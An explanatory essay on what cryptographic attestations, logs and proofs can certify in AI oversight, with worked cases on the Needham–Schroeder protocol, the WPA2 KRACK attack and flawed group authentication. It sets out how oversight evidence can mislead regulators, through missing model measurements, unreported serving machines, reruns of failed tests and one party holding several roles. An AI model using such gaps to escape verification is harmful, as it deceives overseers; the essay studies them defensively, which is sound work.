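# What cryptographic attestations for AI oversight certify, and what they do not

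## What attestations, logs and proofs state, and for whom

A cryptographic attestation is a signed statement about the state or conduct of a computer system, meant for someone who cannot inspect the system. Companies already use attestations to decide whether a laptop may join an office network, and websites use them to check that the device reading a customer's fingerprint is genuine. Developers, regulators and standards bodies now propose them for AI oversight, for example as evidence that a company ran the safety test it promised or that it serves the model it says it serves.

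The evidence is the signed data itself, before anyone has judged what it shows. The claim is the statement in ordinary language that someone offers the evidence to support, such as "our model passed its safety test". Even without forgery, a claim can be false while the evidence is valid in every technical respect, because the claim goes beyond what the data show. What the data can support depends on how machines produce them and how people check them.

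### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, one of the functions in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line note or the weights of a large model. A hash function is considered secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages that share one. A digest can therefore stand in for a file. Changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the digest, but the digest doesn't show whether the file is any good.

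To use digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the recipient can use the signature to detect changes to the data, identify the signer, and show a third party who signed. All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and NIST warns that a product that follows the standard does not make the system around it secure. Checking a signature also does not establish whether the signed statement is true, so a false statement can pass.

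A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking party picks anew for each exchange. The other party must include it in what it signs, so the signature cannot be a copy from an earlier exchange. This property is called freshness. Without a nonce or a similar mechanism, a protocol is open to replay, in which an attacker resends old messages as if they were new. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (Toorani, 2016) lists timestamps and counters as other ways to provide freshness.

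### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that protects the code and data in it and can sign reports about what it loaded. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk he gave as director of an industry consortium for protected hardware, Bursell imagined asking a colleague to run a program in a TEE and being told that it was done. He wanted a TEE because he did not trust the colleague with the program, so the colleague's answer gives him no assurance. Remote attestation replaces that answer with a report signed by the chip.

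The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. It describes the parts that any attestation protocol needs without prescribing a particular protocol.

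The sequence starts when the machine does. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each of these hashes is a measurement. On many machines a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds the measurements in registers that software cannot overwrite at will. Software can only extend a register, which means that the chip computes

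$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $R$ is the register's value, $m$ the new measurement, $H$ the hash function, and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which the machine loaded them. A malicious component that loads late cannot remove its own trace, because it would have to find an input that brings the register back to an innocent value, and a secure hash function makes that infeasible. The scheme does have a floor. Nothing sits beneath the first piece of measuring code to measure it, so the checker has to accept that code (the "root of trust") on the manufacturer's word.

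Next, the party that checks the machine sends a nonce. The hardware signs the register values and the nonce together, with a private key that should never leave the chip. Most designs let the signature cover some extra bytes as well. Engineers use these bytes for binding, which cryptographically ties two things together, such as a report and a network connection, so that nobody can swap either one unnoticed.

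The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the checker chose that number. The measurements in the report may date from a boot weeks earlier, and Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to make sure they are still accurate.

A signature from an unknown key shows little, so the chip's maker issues a signed certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain type. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft update to RFC 9334, describes the chain of signatures in a typical machine. The firmware's key signs the state of the operating system, a hardware key signs the state of the firmware, and the vendor's key signs the identity of the hardware. The chain ends at the vendor, a company whose root certificate the checker has stored in advance, and the checker accepts whatever leads back to that certificate.

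Finally the checker compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements it expects to see if the machine loaded the approved software. RFC 9334 gives each participant in the sequence a role:

| Role | Task | Example in an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attester, or prover | Produces the evidence | A server that runs the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its keys | The chip's manufacturer |
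| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The developer of the server's software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer or a regulator |

One company can fill several of the five roles in the table. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM's specifications, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. A customer has some protection against the vendor and the operator colluding when they are separate firms, but if a single firm makes the chip, runs the machine and operates the verifier, the customer is trusting one party in all three roles.

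The relying party usually does not read the evidence. In RFC 9334's passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, passes it unread to a verifier, and gets a result back. A regulator who receives a passing result under either model is relying on a policy that the verifier's owner wrote.

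The verdict on a measurement can also change while the measurement stays the same. Thaler and colleagues describe a manufacturer that vouches for any device whose firmware has digest H. After someone discovers a vulnerability in that firmware, the manufacturer issues a second statement that devices with digest H are untrusted. Both statements have valid signatures, so a verifier that has only the older one will keep approving the device.

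Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a small version of the whole sequence. He hashed a record of an AI agent's action together with a fresh nonce, then had a TPM sign the hash along with its registers, one of which held a measurement representing the model. The check accepted the valid report. It flagged a mismatch when he changed the model's measurement, refused an old report under a new nonce, and rejected a forged action record attached to a genuine report. The TPM was a software emulator and the model's measurement was a placeholder digest not computed from any weights, so the experiment supports the logic of the binding but does not show how well real hardware resists tampering by its owner.

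### Three families of evidence

A hardware report shows what a machine loaded, but what the program then did must be inferred, and the reliability of that inference depends on how well someone knows the code. The Trusted Computing Group says a software hash means little to a customer until it can be linked to something concrete, such as an audit of that software or a public copy that outsiders can examine.

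Logs show what someone recorded. In the simplest tamper-evident design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a later change to entry 50 breaks the link to entry 51. A transparency log is a public append-only list whose operator cannot alter past entries undetected, and it can provide short proofs that a particular entry is in the list. Both designs make changes to existing entries detectable, but they don't reveal events that nobody recorded. Sokolov points out that every field in an AI agent's signed log comes from the same software whose trustworthiness is in doubt. If the operator has quietly replaced the model, the log can be complete and correctly signed and still describe a system that was not running.

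A mathematical proof shows what someone computed. If a model with weights $w$ computes $f(w,x)$ on an input $x$, a prover can convince a verifier of a statement such as "I know weights $w$ with digest $c$ for which $f(w,x)=y$". If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about $w$. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement of this kind, except with negligible probability. This holds even if the chip is not genuine or the operator is dishonest, which makes proofs attractive where hardware is suspect. Proving requires heavy computation, since the prover has to rewrite the model as a large system of equations. The proof does not show where $x$ came from, or whether the public gets its answers from $w$ or from some other model.

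The families can work together, and they fail for different reasons. A hardware report becomes worthless if an attacker extracts the chip's key. A proof would be unaffected, but it fails if the underlying mathematics is broken or if the equations describe the wrong computation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an outsider who reruns the model on the same input will often get a different answer. Sokolov concedes that his method ties one output to one attested machine state but does not show that the model would give that output again.

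### What formal analysis establishes

Checking that a protocol, a whole exchange of messages, works as intended is harder than checking the single pieces of evidence discussed so far, because an attacker can interfere with each message and run several exchanges at once. Formal analysis is a mathematical check, often by a computer tool, that a model of a protocol has a stated property.

In a simplified version of the exchange above, the verifier sends a nonce $n$, and the prover returns a measurement $m$ and a signature over $n$ and $m$. The analyst writes down what each party does, then a threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do, and finally the property to check. The usual attacker, as in the model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983, can read, delete, reorder, redirect and insert messages, but does not hold the prover's private key. The property might be,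 for example, that whenever the verifier accepts $m$ with nonce $n$, the prover's hardware signed $m$ after the verifier chose $n$.

A successful analysis shows that a particular property holds in a particular model. The property above doesn't mention the network connection on which the report arrived, so the analysis gives no assurance about which machine is at the other end. The model may also leave out an attacker who exists. The standard example is the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which was analysed in 1989 and broken in 1995. A proof whose model leaves out attacks that can happen in practice still rules out the attacks inside the model, so Toorani is perhaps too harsh in calling such a proof useless.

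Two traditions of formal analysis make different simplifications. Symbolic tools such as ProVerif treat cryptography as perfect. They assume that only the key's holder can make a signature and that the attacker can combine messages only by rules the analyst has listed. Under those rules, the tool can consider every way of combining messages from any number of sessions, far more than a person could check by hand. It may report that the property holds, produce an attack, or fail to reach an answer. It will not find an attack that exploits a weakness in the signature algorithm itself, because its model leaves out such weaknesses.

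The other tradition, computational proof, treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program that finishes in a feasible time. The proof is a reduction. It shows how to turn any program $A$ that breaks the protocol into a program $B$ that solves a mathematical problem which experts believe to be hard. A typical result has the form

$$\Pr[A \text{ breaks the protocol}] \;\le\; q \cdot \Pr[B \text{ solves the hard problem}] + \delta$$

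where $q$ might be the number of sessions that the attacker can observe and $\delta$ is a tiny remainder. If nobody can solve the problem with more than a negligible chance, nobody can break the protocol in the model either. This is closer to real cryptography than the symbolic picture, though the proofs are long and people make mistakes in them.

The problem is still only believed to be hard, and such beliefs can be wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators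 of national security systems to move to those standards faster and to build systems that can change algorithms easily (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic paper with new quantum methods for attacking two of the newer standards, one of which, ML-DSA, is a signature scheme. The attack would take more operations than the universe has atoms, and three companion papers strengthen the case for the same family of algorithms. This matters for attestation mostly because chips and signed records stay in use for years. Once someone can break a signature algorithm, a new signature made with it no longer supports any claim, even if the protocol around it is sound.

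### A lab, a regulator and a safety test

In a hypothetical example, a lab tells a regulator that the model it serves passed the safety test. The test program runs in a TEE, sends the model 2,000 dangerous requests and prints "passed" if the model complies with fewer than 20. The program also hashes the model's weights. The hardware signs a report containing the program's measurement, the weights' digest, the result and the regulator's nonce, and every signature is valid.

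The lab's sentence looks like one claim, but it contains at least five statements.

| Statement | Can cryptography support it? | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed these bytes | Yes | The key is secret and the algorithm unbroken |
| The machine loaded this test program | Yes, through a hardware report | The chip is intact and the reference value correct |
| The program ran on this model | Yes, if the report or a proof covers the weights | The program does what its authors say it does |
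| The tested model is the one the lab serves | In part | Evidence covers every serving machine |
| The test measures safety | No | The test's designers are right about the dangers |

The third statement can easily be missing. Measuring a machine's boot software is routine, but measuring the model takes extra engineering that, as Sokolov notes, not all deployments do. Without that measurement, the regulator would learn that a genuine test program ran, but not on which model. Even with it, the report describes a single run and doesn't count earlier ones, so a model that failed four times before passing could come with the same evidence as one that passed the first time.

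For the fourth statement, the regulator needs reports from the machines that answer the public. Suppose the lab says it runs 400 of these machines, and 380 of them send reports with the right digest. Coverage, the share of the relevant activity that the evidence describes at all, is then 95 per cent if the lab's total is correct, but no chip has signed that total.

Digests are also a poor guide to the model's behavior, which is what the regulator cares about. If the lab fine-tunes the model slightly the following week, the digest changes completely and the old test result no longer applies to the served model, even if the model behaves almost as before. The same weights can also behave quite differently with a different system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or a weaker content filter, but the digest of the weights stays the same.

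No key or hash shows whether the fifth statement is true, and that is presumably the statement the regulator cares about most. Two thousand requests may miss the ones that matter, or the threshold of 20 may be far too generous. The evidence still has some use. If the regulator trusts the chip's maker and has read the program, it need not argue with the lab about which test ran on which weights, and can concentrate on whether the test is any good.

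### What to ask of a case

A reader can see these differences in any such evidence by asking what it binds, whom the relying party must trust, and what it leaves out.

In the invented case, the report binds a result to a program, a set of weights and a nonce, but it does not bind any of these to the machines that serve the public. Asking about binding means naming both of the things that are bound together, since "the report is signed" names only one.

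Trust assumptions are the things that must be true, or the parties that must be honest, for the evidence to support the claim. The regulator here relies on the chip's manufacturer, whoever supplied the reference value, the verifier, and the physical security of a machine in the lab's own building. Sokolov observes that hardware attestation moves trust rather than removing it. That can still be an improvement if the trust moves from the lab to someone with less to gain from a false claim.

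Omissions are the hardest of the three to find, because a verifier checks only the data it receives. The 20 machines that sent no report produced no failed signature or mismatched digest, so the regulator can notice them only if it knows from another source that they exist.

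## The Needham–Schroeder protocol: analysed in 1989, broken in 1995

An authentication protocol is an exchange of messages meant to assure two parties that they are talking to each other. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several for networks too large to have one central machine that knows every user. Like Dolev and Yao five years later, they assumed an attacker who controls the network. They conceded that this might look extreme but thought it the only safe view for a designer. They also warned that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that rarely show up in normal operation, and asked for methods to check them. One of their own protocols contained such an error, which nobody published for 17 years.

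### The three messages

The protocol relies on public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob, who holds the matching private key, can decrypt it. Unlike a signature, this encryption does not show who wrote the message.

The full protocol has seven messages, four of which serve only to fetch the two parties' public keys from a server. Parties who already have the keys can skip those four. Let $K_a$ and $K_b$ be the public keys of Alice ($A$) and Bob ($B$), $N_a$ and $N_b$ the nonces they pick, and $\{X\}_K$ the text $X$ encrypted with key $K$. The core of the protocol is then:

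$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & A \to B:\ \{N_a, A\}_{K_b} \\
2.\quad & B \to A:\ \{N_a, N_b\}_{K_a} \\
3.\quad & A \to B:\ \{N_b\}_{K_b}
\end{aligned}
$$

Bob learns from message 1 only that someone using the name Alice wants to talk to him. Alice should conclude from message 2 that Bob is answering now, because $N_a$ is new and only Bob could have decrypted it. Bob should conclude the same about Alice from message 3, since only she could have decrypted message 2 and read $N_b$.

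The nonces have to be secret as well as fresh, because each party treats the return of its nonce as proof of the other's identity. Needham and Schroeder also suggested numbering later messages starting from a nonce, so that an outsider who didn't know the nonce could not insert a forgery.

Message 1 contains Alice's name, but message 2 contains no name. Needham and Schroeder explained elsewhere in the paper that if a server's reply left out the intended recipient's name, an intruder could get Alice to talk to the wrong party without her noticing. They did not extend the argument to message 2, presumably because the return of $N_a$ seemed to identify Bob well enough.

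### What the 1989 analysis derived

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, supplied one of the checking methods that Needham and Schroeder had asked for, so Needham helped to analyse his own protocol. Their system, known as BAN logic after their initials, tracks what each party is entitled to believe. The analyst rewrites every message as a formula that expresses its meaning, a step called idealisation, then lists the parties' initial beliefs and applies a small set of rules. Two of the rules do most of the work here. The first concerns secrets:

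$$
\frac{P \text{ believes } Y \text{ is a secret shared with } Q \qquad P \text{ sees } X \text{ combined with } Y}{P \text{ believes } Q \text{ once said } X}
$$

The second concerns freshness:

$$
\frac{P \text{ believes } X \text{ is fresh} \qquad P \text{ believes } Q \text{ once said } X}{P \text{ believes } Q \text{ believes } X}
$$

The idealised messages contain a good deal more than the real ones:

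| Message | What the sender encrypts | What the formula states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N_a$ and Alice's name | $N_a$ |
| 2 | $N_a$ and $N_b$ | $N_b$ is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, with $N_a$ as proof of origin |
| 3 | $N_b$ | $N_a$ is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, and Bob believes the same of $N_b$, with $N_b$ as proof of origin |

Burrows and colleagues justified the extra content by arguing that a party would not send the message unless it held those beliefs.

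Bob starts out believing that $N_b$ is fresh and is a secret between him and Alice. When $N_b$ comes back in message 3, the first rule lets him conclude that Alice sent it, and the second that she currently believes what the formula states. He therefore believes that Alice believes $N_a$ is their shared secret. Alice reaches the corresponding belief about Bob and $N_b$.

This result is much weaker than "the protocol is secure". It concerns beliefs, and Burrows and colleagues wrote that some beliefs in their model are false. The final beliefs are guaranteed to be true only if the initial ones are. One of the initial beliefs is that the nonces are secret. The derivation assumes this, so the analysis could not have shown that the protocol itself discloses a nonce.

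They set another limit on the second page. They allowed for hostile intruders but made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being a person or machine that takes part in the protocol. They also did not try to detect the unauthorised release of secrets. They repeated the first restriction when analysing another protocol. They noticed that one party could pass off an old key as new, but did not count this as a major flaw because they assumed that the principals were not malicious.

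They also found that neither party in the Needham–Schroeder protocol could tell whether the public key it got from the server was current, and their closing table lists the protocol among those with bugs. But they went further than their derivation when they wrote that, after the exchange, Alice and Bob can use the nonces and public keys to transfer data or other keys "securely". A reader who remembered that word but not the restriction on page two would have overestimated what the protocol was safe against.

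They came close to the flaw they had missed when they examined the next protocol, a draft of the X.509 standard. Its third message contained a nonce but not the name of its intended recipient. They showed that if Alice willingly started a session with an intruder, the intruder could use this omission to impersonate her, and they suggested adding Bob's name to the message. They had noticed the problem because the draft made a timestamp check optional, and without that check the logic could not show that the first message was fresh. Their derivation of the nonce exchange in Needham–Schroeder had no such gap, because they had assumed that the nonces were secret.

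### Lowe's dishonest participant

In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) assumed that the intruder, here called Charlie, could be an ordinary user. Charlie has his own keys, and other users may choose to open sessions with him. Lowe showed that if Alice opens a session with Charlie, he can complete a separate session with Bob in which Bob believes he is talking to Alice. Charlie doesn't need to break the encryption or guess a nonce, and Alice follows the protocol throughout.

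The protocol does not bind the nonces in message 2 to the party that sent them. Alice can check that the message contains her own $N_a$, but not who chose $N_b$. If she believes she is talking to Charlie, she will assume $N_b$ is Charlie's and return it to him, even if Bob chose it. Bob then has valid evidence that Alice decrypted his fresh nonce, but he wrongly concludes from it that she is talking to him.

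Charlie can also do damage after the handshake, because he now knows both nonces and can use them to make later messages appear to come from Alice. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank, and Charlie poses as Alice to order a transfer of £1,000 from her account to his.

Lowe's repair adds one name to the second message:

$$2'.\quad B \to A:\ \{B, N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$$

If Alice is expecting a reply from Charlie and finds Bob's name in it, she stops. Charlie cannot swap the name, because he can neither decrypt the message nor build a new one without knowing $N_b$. Lowe took the idea from *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994). Its principle was that when the meaning of a message depends on someone's identity, "it is prudent to mention the principal's name explicitly in the message". Abadi and Needham, two of the three people behind the 1989 analysis, had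 published the remedy a year before Lowe published the flaw. Even so, designers of attested connections have since left out identities in a similar way.

At first Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe. He proved it in 1996 in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. He used FDR, a model checker that searches every state a small model can reach, to test two requirements. The first was that Alice should commit to a session with Bob only if Bob took part in it, and the second was that Bob should commit to a session with Alice only if Alice took part. For the original protocol, FDR confirmed the first and found a counterexample to the second. For the repaired protocol, it found no attack in a system with one initiator and one responder, each running the protocol at most once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system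 would imply an attack on this small one.

Lowe's proof assumes that private keys stay private and that an intruder cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. Some ways of applying a cipher to long messages allow such cutting, and Lowe wrote that his proof is not valid for them.

### How later methods dealt with it

The protocol became a standard test for new methods of analysis. *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* (Meadows) uses it to compare FDR with a special-purpose tool from the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Approaches to Formal Verification of Security Protocols* (Lal, Jain and Chaplot, 2011) goes through a proof in the strand-space method, which represents each party's part in a run as a sequence of messages sent and received. The proof shows that Alice ran the protocol with somebody, but it cannot show that this was Bob, because nothing in message 2 identifies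 the responder.

*The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (Paulson, 2001) is probably the most informative treatment. Paulson defined the set of all possible histories of the network by listing every way a party, honest or not, can add an event. To prove a property, he showed that it holds for the empty history and that adding an event never makes it false. The method puts no limit on the number of users or sessions. The spy in his model controls some compromised users and also takes part as an accepted user.

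Paulson could prove that if neither Alice nor Bob is compromised, $N_a$ stays secret and a reply containing it came from Bob, which is what Alice needs. When he tried to prove that $N_b$ stays secret, he could not rule out one case, which he recognised as Lowe's attack. He could prove only that if Bob gets $N_b$ back, Alice has sent it to somebody, not necessarily Bob. With Bob's name in message 2, the remaining case leads to a contradiction, which completes the proof.

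He also addressed the objection that this is not an attack because anyone careless enough to talk to an enemy cannot expect guarantees. That objection might apply to Alice, but Bob is the one deceived. His guarantee depends on Alice being careful about whom she contacts, not just honest, and he cannot check whether she is careful. Paulson added that the same thing can happen if Alice contacts an honest user whose private key has been stolen. The attack can therefore succeed even if neither Alice nor the person she meant to reach did anything wrong. In AI oversight, it is even harder to assume that participants are honest, because the company that produces the evidence is a legitimate participant and may gain from a false claim.

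Lowe and Paulson both assumed perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) dropped that assumption and proved the repaired protocol secure against active attacks when it is built from standard, provably secure cryptographic components.

Another protocol in Paulson's paper shows how much this can matter. John Bull had designed it to distribute keys along a chain of any number of parties, and Paulson proved that the spy never learns a key meant for two uncompromised users. Other researchers then found an attack on the original design. Bull had hidden each key by combining it with a hash value, which is safe only if each value hides one key, but his design used each value for two. An attacker who obtained one key could therefore learn all the others. Paulson's theorem was true of his model, which replaced Bull's method with perfect encryption. He called the attack "a sobering reminder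 of the limitations of formal methods". He also warned that people easily misinterpret theorems, and asked for a separate guarantee for each participant, since Needham–Schroeder is correct from Alice's point of view but not from Bob's.

### Was the 1989 proof wrong?

Lowe thought so, and in 1996 called it "an incorrect proof". The best evidence for this is the idealisation, where the formula for message 2 mentions both Alice and Bob, although in the real message Bob sends just two numbers. The analysts had in effect repaired the protocol before they checked it. This sort of mistake also occurred elsewhere with BAN logic. Van Oorschot's *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic “failures”* examines two other cases in which critics said that the logic approved unsound protocols, and traces one to misplaced trust in a server and the other to an incorrect idealisation.

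But the rules of the logic let an analyst put a statement into a formula if the recipient can deduce that the sender believed it. If all participants are honest, Alice can deduce this, because only her partner could have returned $N_a$, and an honest partner would have sent its own nonce with it. The idealisation is therefore allowed under the stated assumption, and the steps follow. The premise that fails in Lowe's scenario is Bob's initial belief that only he and Alice know $N_b$.

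So the text better supports the second reading, that the analysis answered a narrower question than its readers thought. Burrows and colleagues asked what honest parties may come to believe, not what a dishonest one can make Bob believe, which was Lowe's question. Burrows and colleagues deserve some of the blame for the misunderstanding. Whether a protocol works depends largely on keeping its nonces secret, but they listed that secrecy as a routine assumption while drawing attention to the freshness of the public keys. Even Paulson credits them with the claim that the nonces become known only to Alice and Bob, which their analysis assumes from the start. Abadi and Tuttle, in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, conceded that the logic had "created some confusion", though it had also exposed serious errors in published protocols. The general style of reasoning survived, and Jacobs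 and Hasuo (2006) built a similar logic on the strand-space model and applied it to this protocol.

Yatapanage and Jones (2024), in *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*, think the trouble began earlier, because neither Needham and Schroeder nor Lowe stated the protocol's overall goal. This is a little unfair to Lowe, whose two requirements for FDR are quite precise. But they are right that proving identity and sharing a secret are different goals. Even the repaired protocol cannot ensure that only Alice and Bob know the nonces, since either of them could pass them on. Yatapanage and Jones also wrote out the assumptions that designers usually leave unsaid. One is that when Alice gets her secret back, the party she first wrote to must have created any new secret that comes with it. If Needham and Schroeder had stated this assumption beside message 2 in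 1978, someone might have noticed that nothing in the message guaranteed it.

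## The WPA2 Wi-Fi handshake: a proof that left out a step

The analysis of Needham–Schroeder had not allowed for a dishonest participant, whereas the analysis of WPA2 left out something an honest device does. WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks for much of the past two decades. Its analysts allowed for attackers on the network, and most of what they proved was right, but they omitted the step in which a device starts using the new key, which it sometimes does more than once.

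### Four messages and a key

When a laptop joins a home network, it and the router already share a secret, which both compute from the Wi-Fi password. The four-way handshake turns this secret into a new session key for each connection and lets each side check that the other knows the secret. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, describe an undisturbed run in four steps:

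1. The router sends a nonce, $N_R$.
2. The laptop picks its own nonce, $N_C$, and computes the session key. It sends $N_C$ with an authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the session key can compute.
3. The router computes the same key and checks the code. It then sends the group key, which protects traffic meant for every device on the network, encrypted and with a code of its own.
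4. The laptop checks this code, starts using both keys and sends a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, the router starts using the session key too.

The session key is

$$K = \mathrm{KDF}(P, N_R, N_C)$$

where $P$ is the shared secret and KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a key. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, add that the hardware addresses of both devices go into the calculation as well. This binds the key to two particular machines, much as Lowe's repair bound a reply to Bob's name.

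In the Wi-Fi standard, deriving a key and installing it are separate steps. A device can encrypt with a key only after installing it, and installation also resets the counter that WPA2 uses to number packets. WPA2 mixes each packet's number into the encryption so that the same text encrypts differently each time. Engineers call this number a nonce too, but unlike the nonces in the handshake, it can be predictable as long as it never repeats under the same key.

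### What the 2005 proof covered

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) analyses the amendment to the Wi-Fi standard that defines the handshake. It covers networks where the shared secret comes from TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, rather than a password. It gives separate proofs for TLS, the four-way handshake and a shorter handshake that later distributes new group keys, then shows that the proved properties still hold when the parts run together. According to Cremers and colleagues, the results included the secrecy of the session key and authentication between the two sides.

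In the 2005 model, each party goes through its steps once, in order. Real devices sometimes have to repeat steps because radio links lose messages. If the router doesn't receive message 4, which confirms message 3, it sends message 3 again, since either one could have been lost. A laptop that had already received the first copy would then reinstall the same key and reset its packet counter. The standard allowed this, so a compliant device could reuse packet numbers.

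According to the abstract of the 2005 paper, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". A reader could easily have assumed that these included recovery from lost messages.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the flaw in 2017, more than a decade after the proof. They showed that an attacker can deliberately cause the second installation by interfering with message delivery, and they named this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. Because the flaw was in the standard, some variant of the attack worked against every implementation of WPA2.

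### Why a repeated number is so damaging

WPA2's encryption methods produce a keystream, a string of random-looking bits that depends on the key $K$ and the packet number $n$. The sender combines it with the message bit by bit, an operation written $\oplus$. If two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ go out under the same key and number, the encrypted versions are

$$c_1 = m_1 \oplus S(K,n), \qquad c_2 = m_2 \oplus S(K,n)$$

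and combining them cancels the keystream:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

Anyone who knows or can guess one message can therefore read the other without learning $K$. Reuse lets an attacker decrypt and replay packets under all three of WPA2's encryption methods. The attacker can also forge packets in one direction under TKIP and in both directions under GCMP.

So an attacker could read the traffic although the session key stayed secret, as He and colleagues had proved it would. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that other researchers had also proved the encryption secure, but nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together. The encryption is secure only if packet numbers don't repeat. The handshake proof showed that the key was secret, but did not cover whether the device that received it would keep those numbers unique. Toorani lists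 the composition of protocols as a separate problem because large protocols often consist of smaller ones. Evidence about AI systems has the same structure when it combines a chip's report, a network connection and a log.

Cremers et al. found three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the attack. He et al. did not represent the properties of the encryption, left out the repeated steps, and modelled only the counter for group keys. They also stated that this counter always increases, which is not true of devices that follow the standard. The usual account, that the proof was sound but answered a narrower question, is therefore a little too generous. It fits the result about the session key, but not the false statement about the group-key counter.

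*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, is more sceptical still, saying that somebody had formally analysed the handshake "at least, for some definition of the term". That seems harsh on He and colleagues, whose model was probably a reasonable first attempt at analysing a standard that by 2016 ran to more than 3,000 pages. The problem arose later, when people treated the handshake's security as settled.

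### Repairing the protocol twice

The obvious repair is to stop a device from resetting the packet counter of a key it is already using. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed this in 2017 with only an informal argument that it would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different rule. A year later, the two researchers bypassed both versions. A device can also receive group keys through a power-saving feature, and the official rule did not prevent an old group key from being reinstalled after a newer one had replaced it. They also found the same weakness in two more Wi-Fi handshakes and mistakes in some vendors' patches. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and asked for a formal model of the standard.

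Cremers and colleagues built one with Tamarin, a symbolic tool like ProVerif. They modelled the repeated messages, the power-saving feature and the queue in which messages wait before a device encrypts them. In their model, any number of devices could run any number of sessions, and the attacker could learn some users' long-term secrets.

They also dropped the usual symbolic assumption that encryption is perfect. In their model, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted under the same key and packet number immediately learns the key. In practice the attacker gains less than that, so a protocol that is secure in the model has some margin of safety.

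Tamarin found the key reinstallation attacks in the unrepaired protocol. Two repairs forbid a device from resetting the counter of an installed key and require it to delete its group key before going to sleep. With both in place, Cremers and colleagues used about 70 lemmas to prove that the session and group keys stay secret and that the two sides authenticate each other. Tamarin proved nearly all the lemmas in roughly two hours. Almost all of that time went to two lemmas stating that devices never reuse packet numbers, which nobody had tried to prove in 2005.

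The new proof has its own gaps. Cremers and colleagues did not prove that a receiving device never reinstalls an old group key, although Vanhoef and Piessens's 2018 work had dealt with that problem. Such a reinstallation lets an attacker replay group messages but does not violate any of the properties they proved. In their abstract, they present the work as the first security argument that patched WPA2 "meets its claimed security guarantees", and this exception appears only several pages later. They also assumed that a single session never runs the four-way handshake and the group-key handshake at the same time. They believe the standard requires this, but had to infer it from several passages.

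### A theorem about attackers who behave

He et al. left out part of the protocol. An analyst can also describe a protocol fully but make wrong assumptions about the attacker. Mitchell (2021) found this in *Provably insecure group authentication*, which examines two schemes, from 2013 and 2019, whose designers had published security theorems.

In both schemes, a trusted manager gives each member of a group a secret credential. Members who want to confirm that they are all present each broadcast a value computed from their credentials. Every member then combines the values and compares the result with a reference that the manager supplied in advance. If the two match, everyone counts as authenticated.

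Nobody checks the values individually, and the expected result is the same whichever members take part, so the check does not establish who took part. An attacker can therefore convince a member that a group is present when it isn't.

According to the 2013 theorem, the scheme is secure. Its proof is meant to show that an attacker cannot forge a genuine member's value, but an attacker doesn't need to forge one. The designer assumed one method of attack and argued against it, and Mitchell concludes that the result is "demonstrably not a theorem at all".

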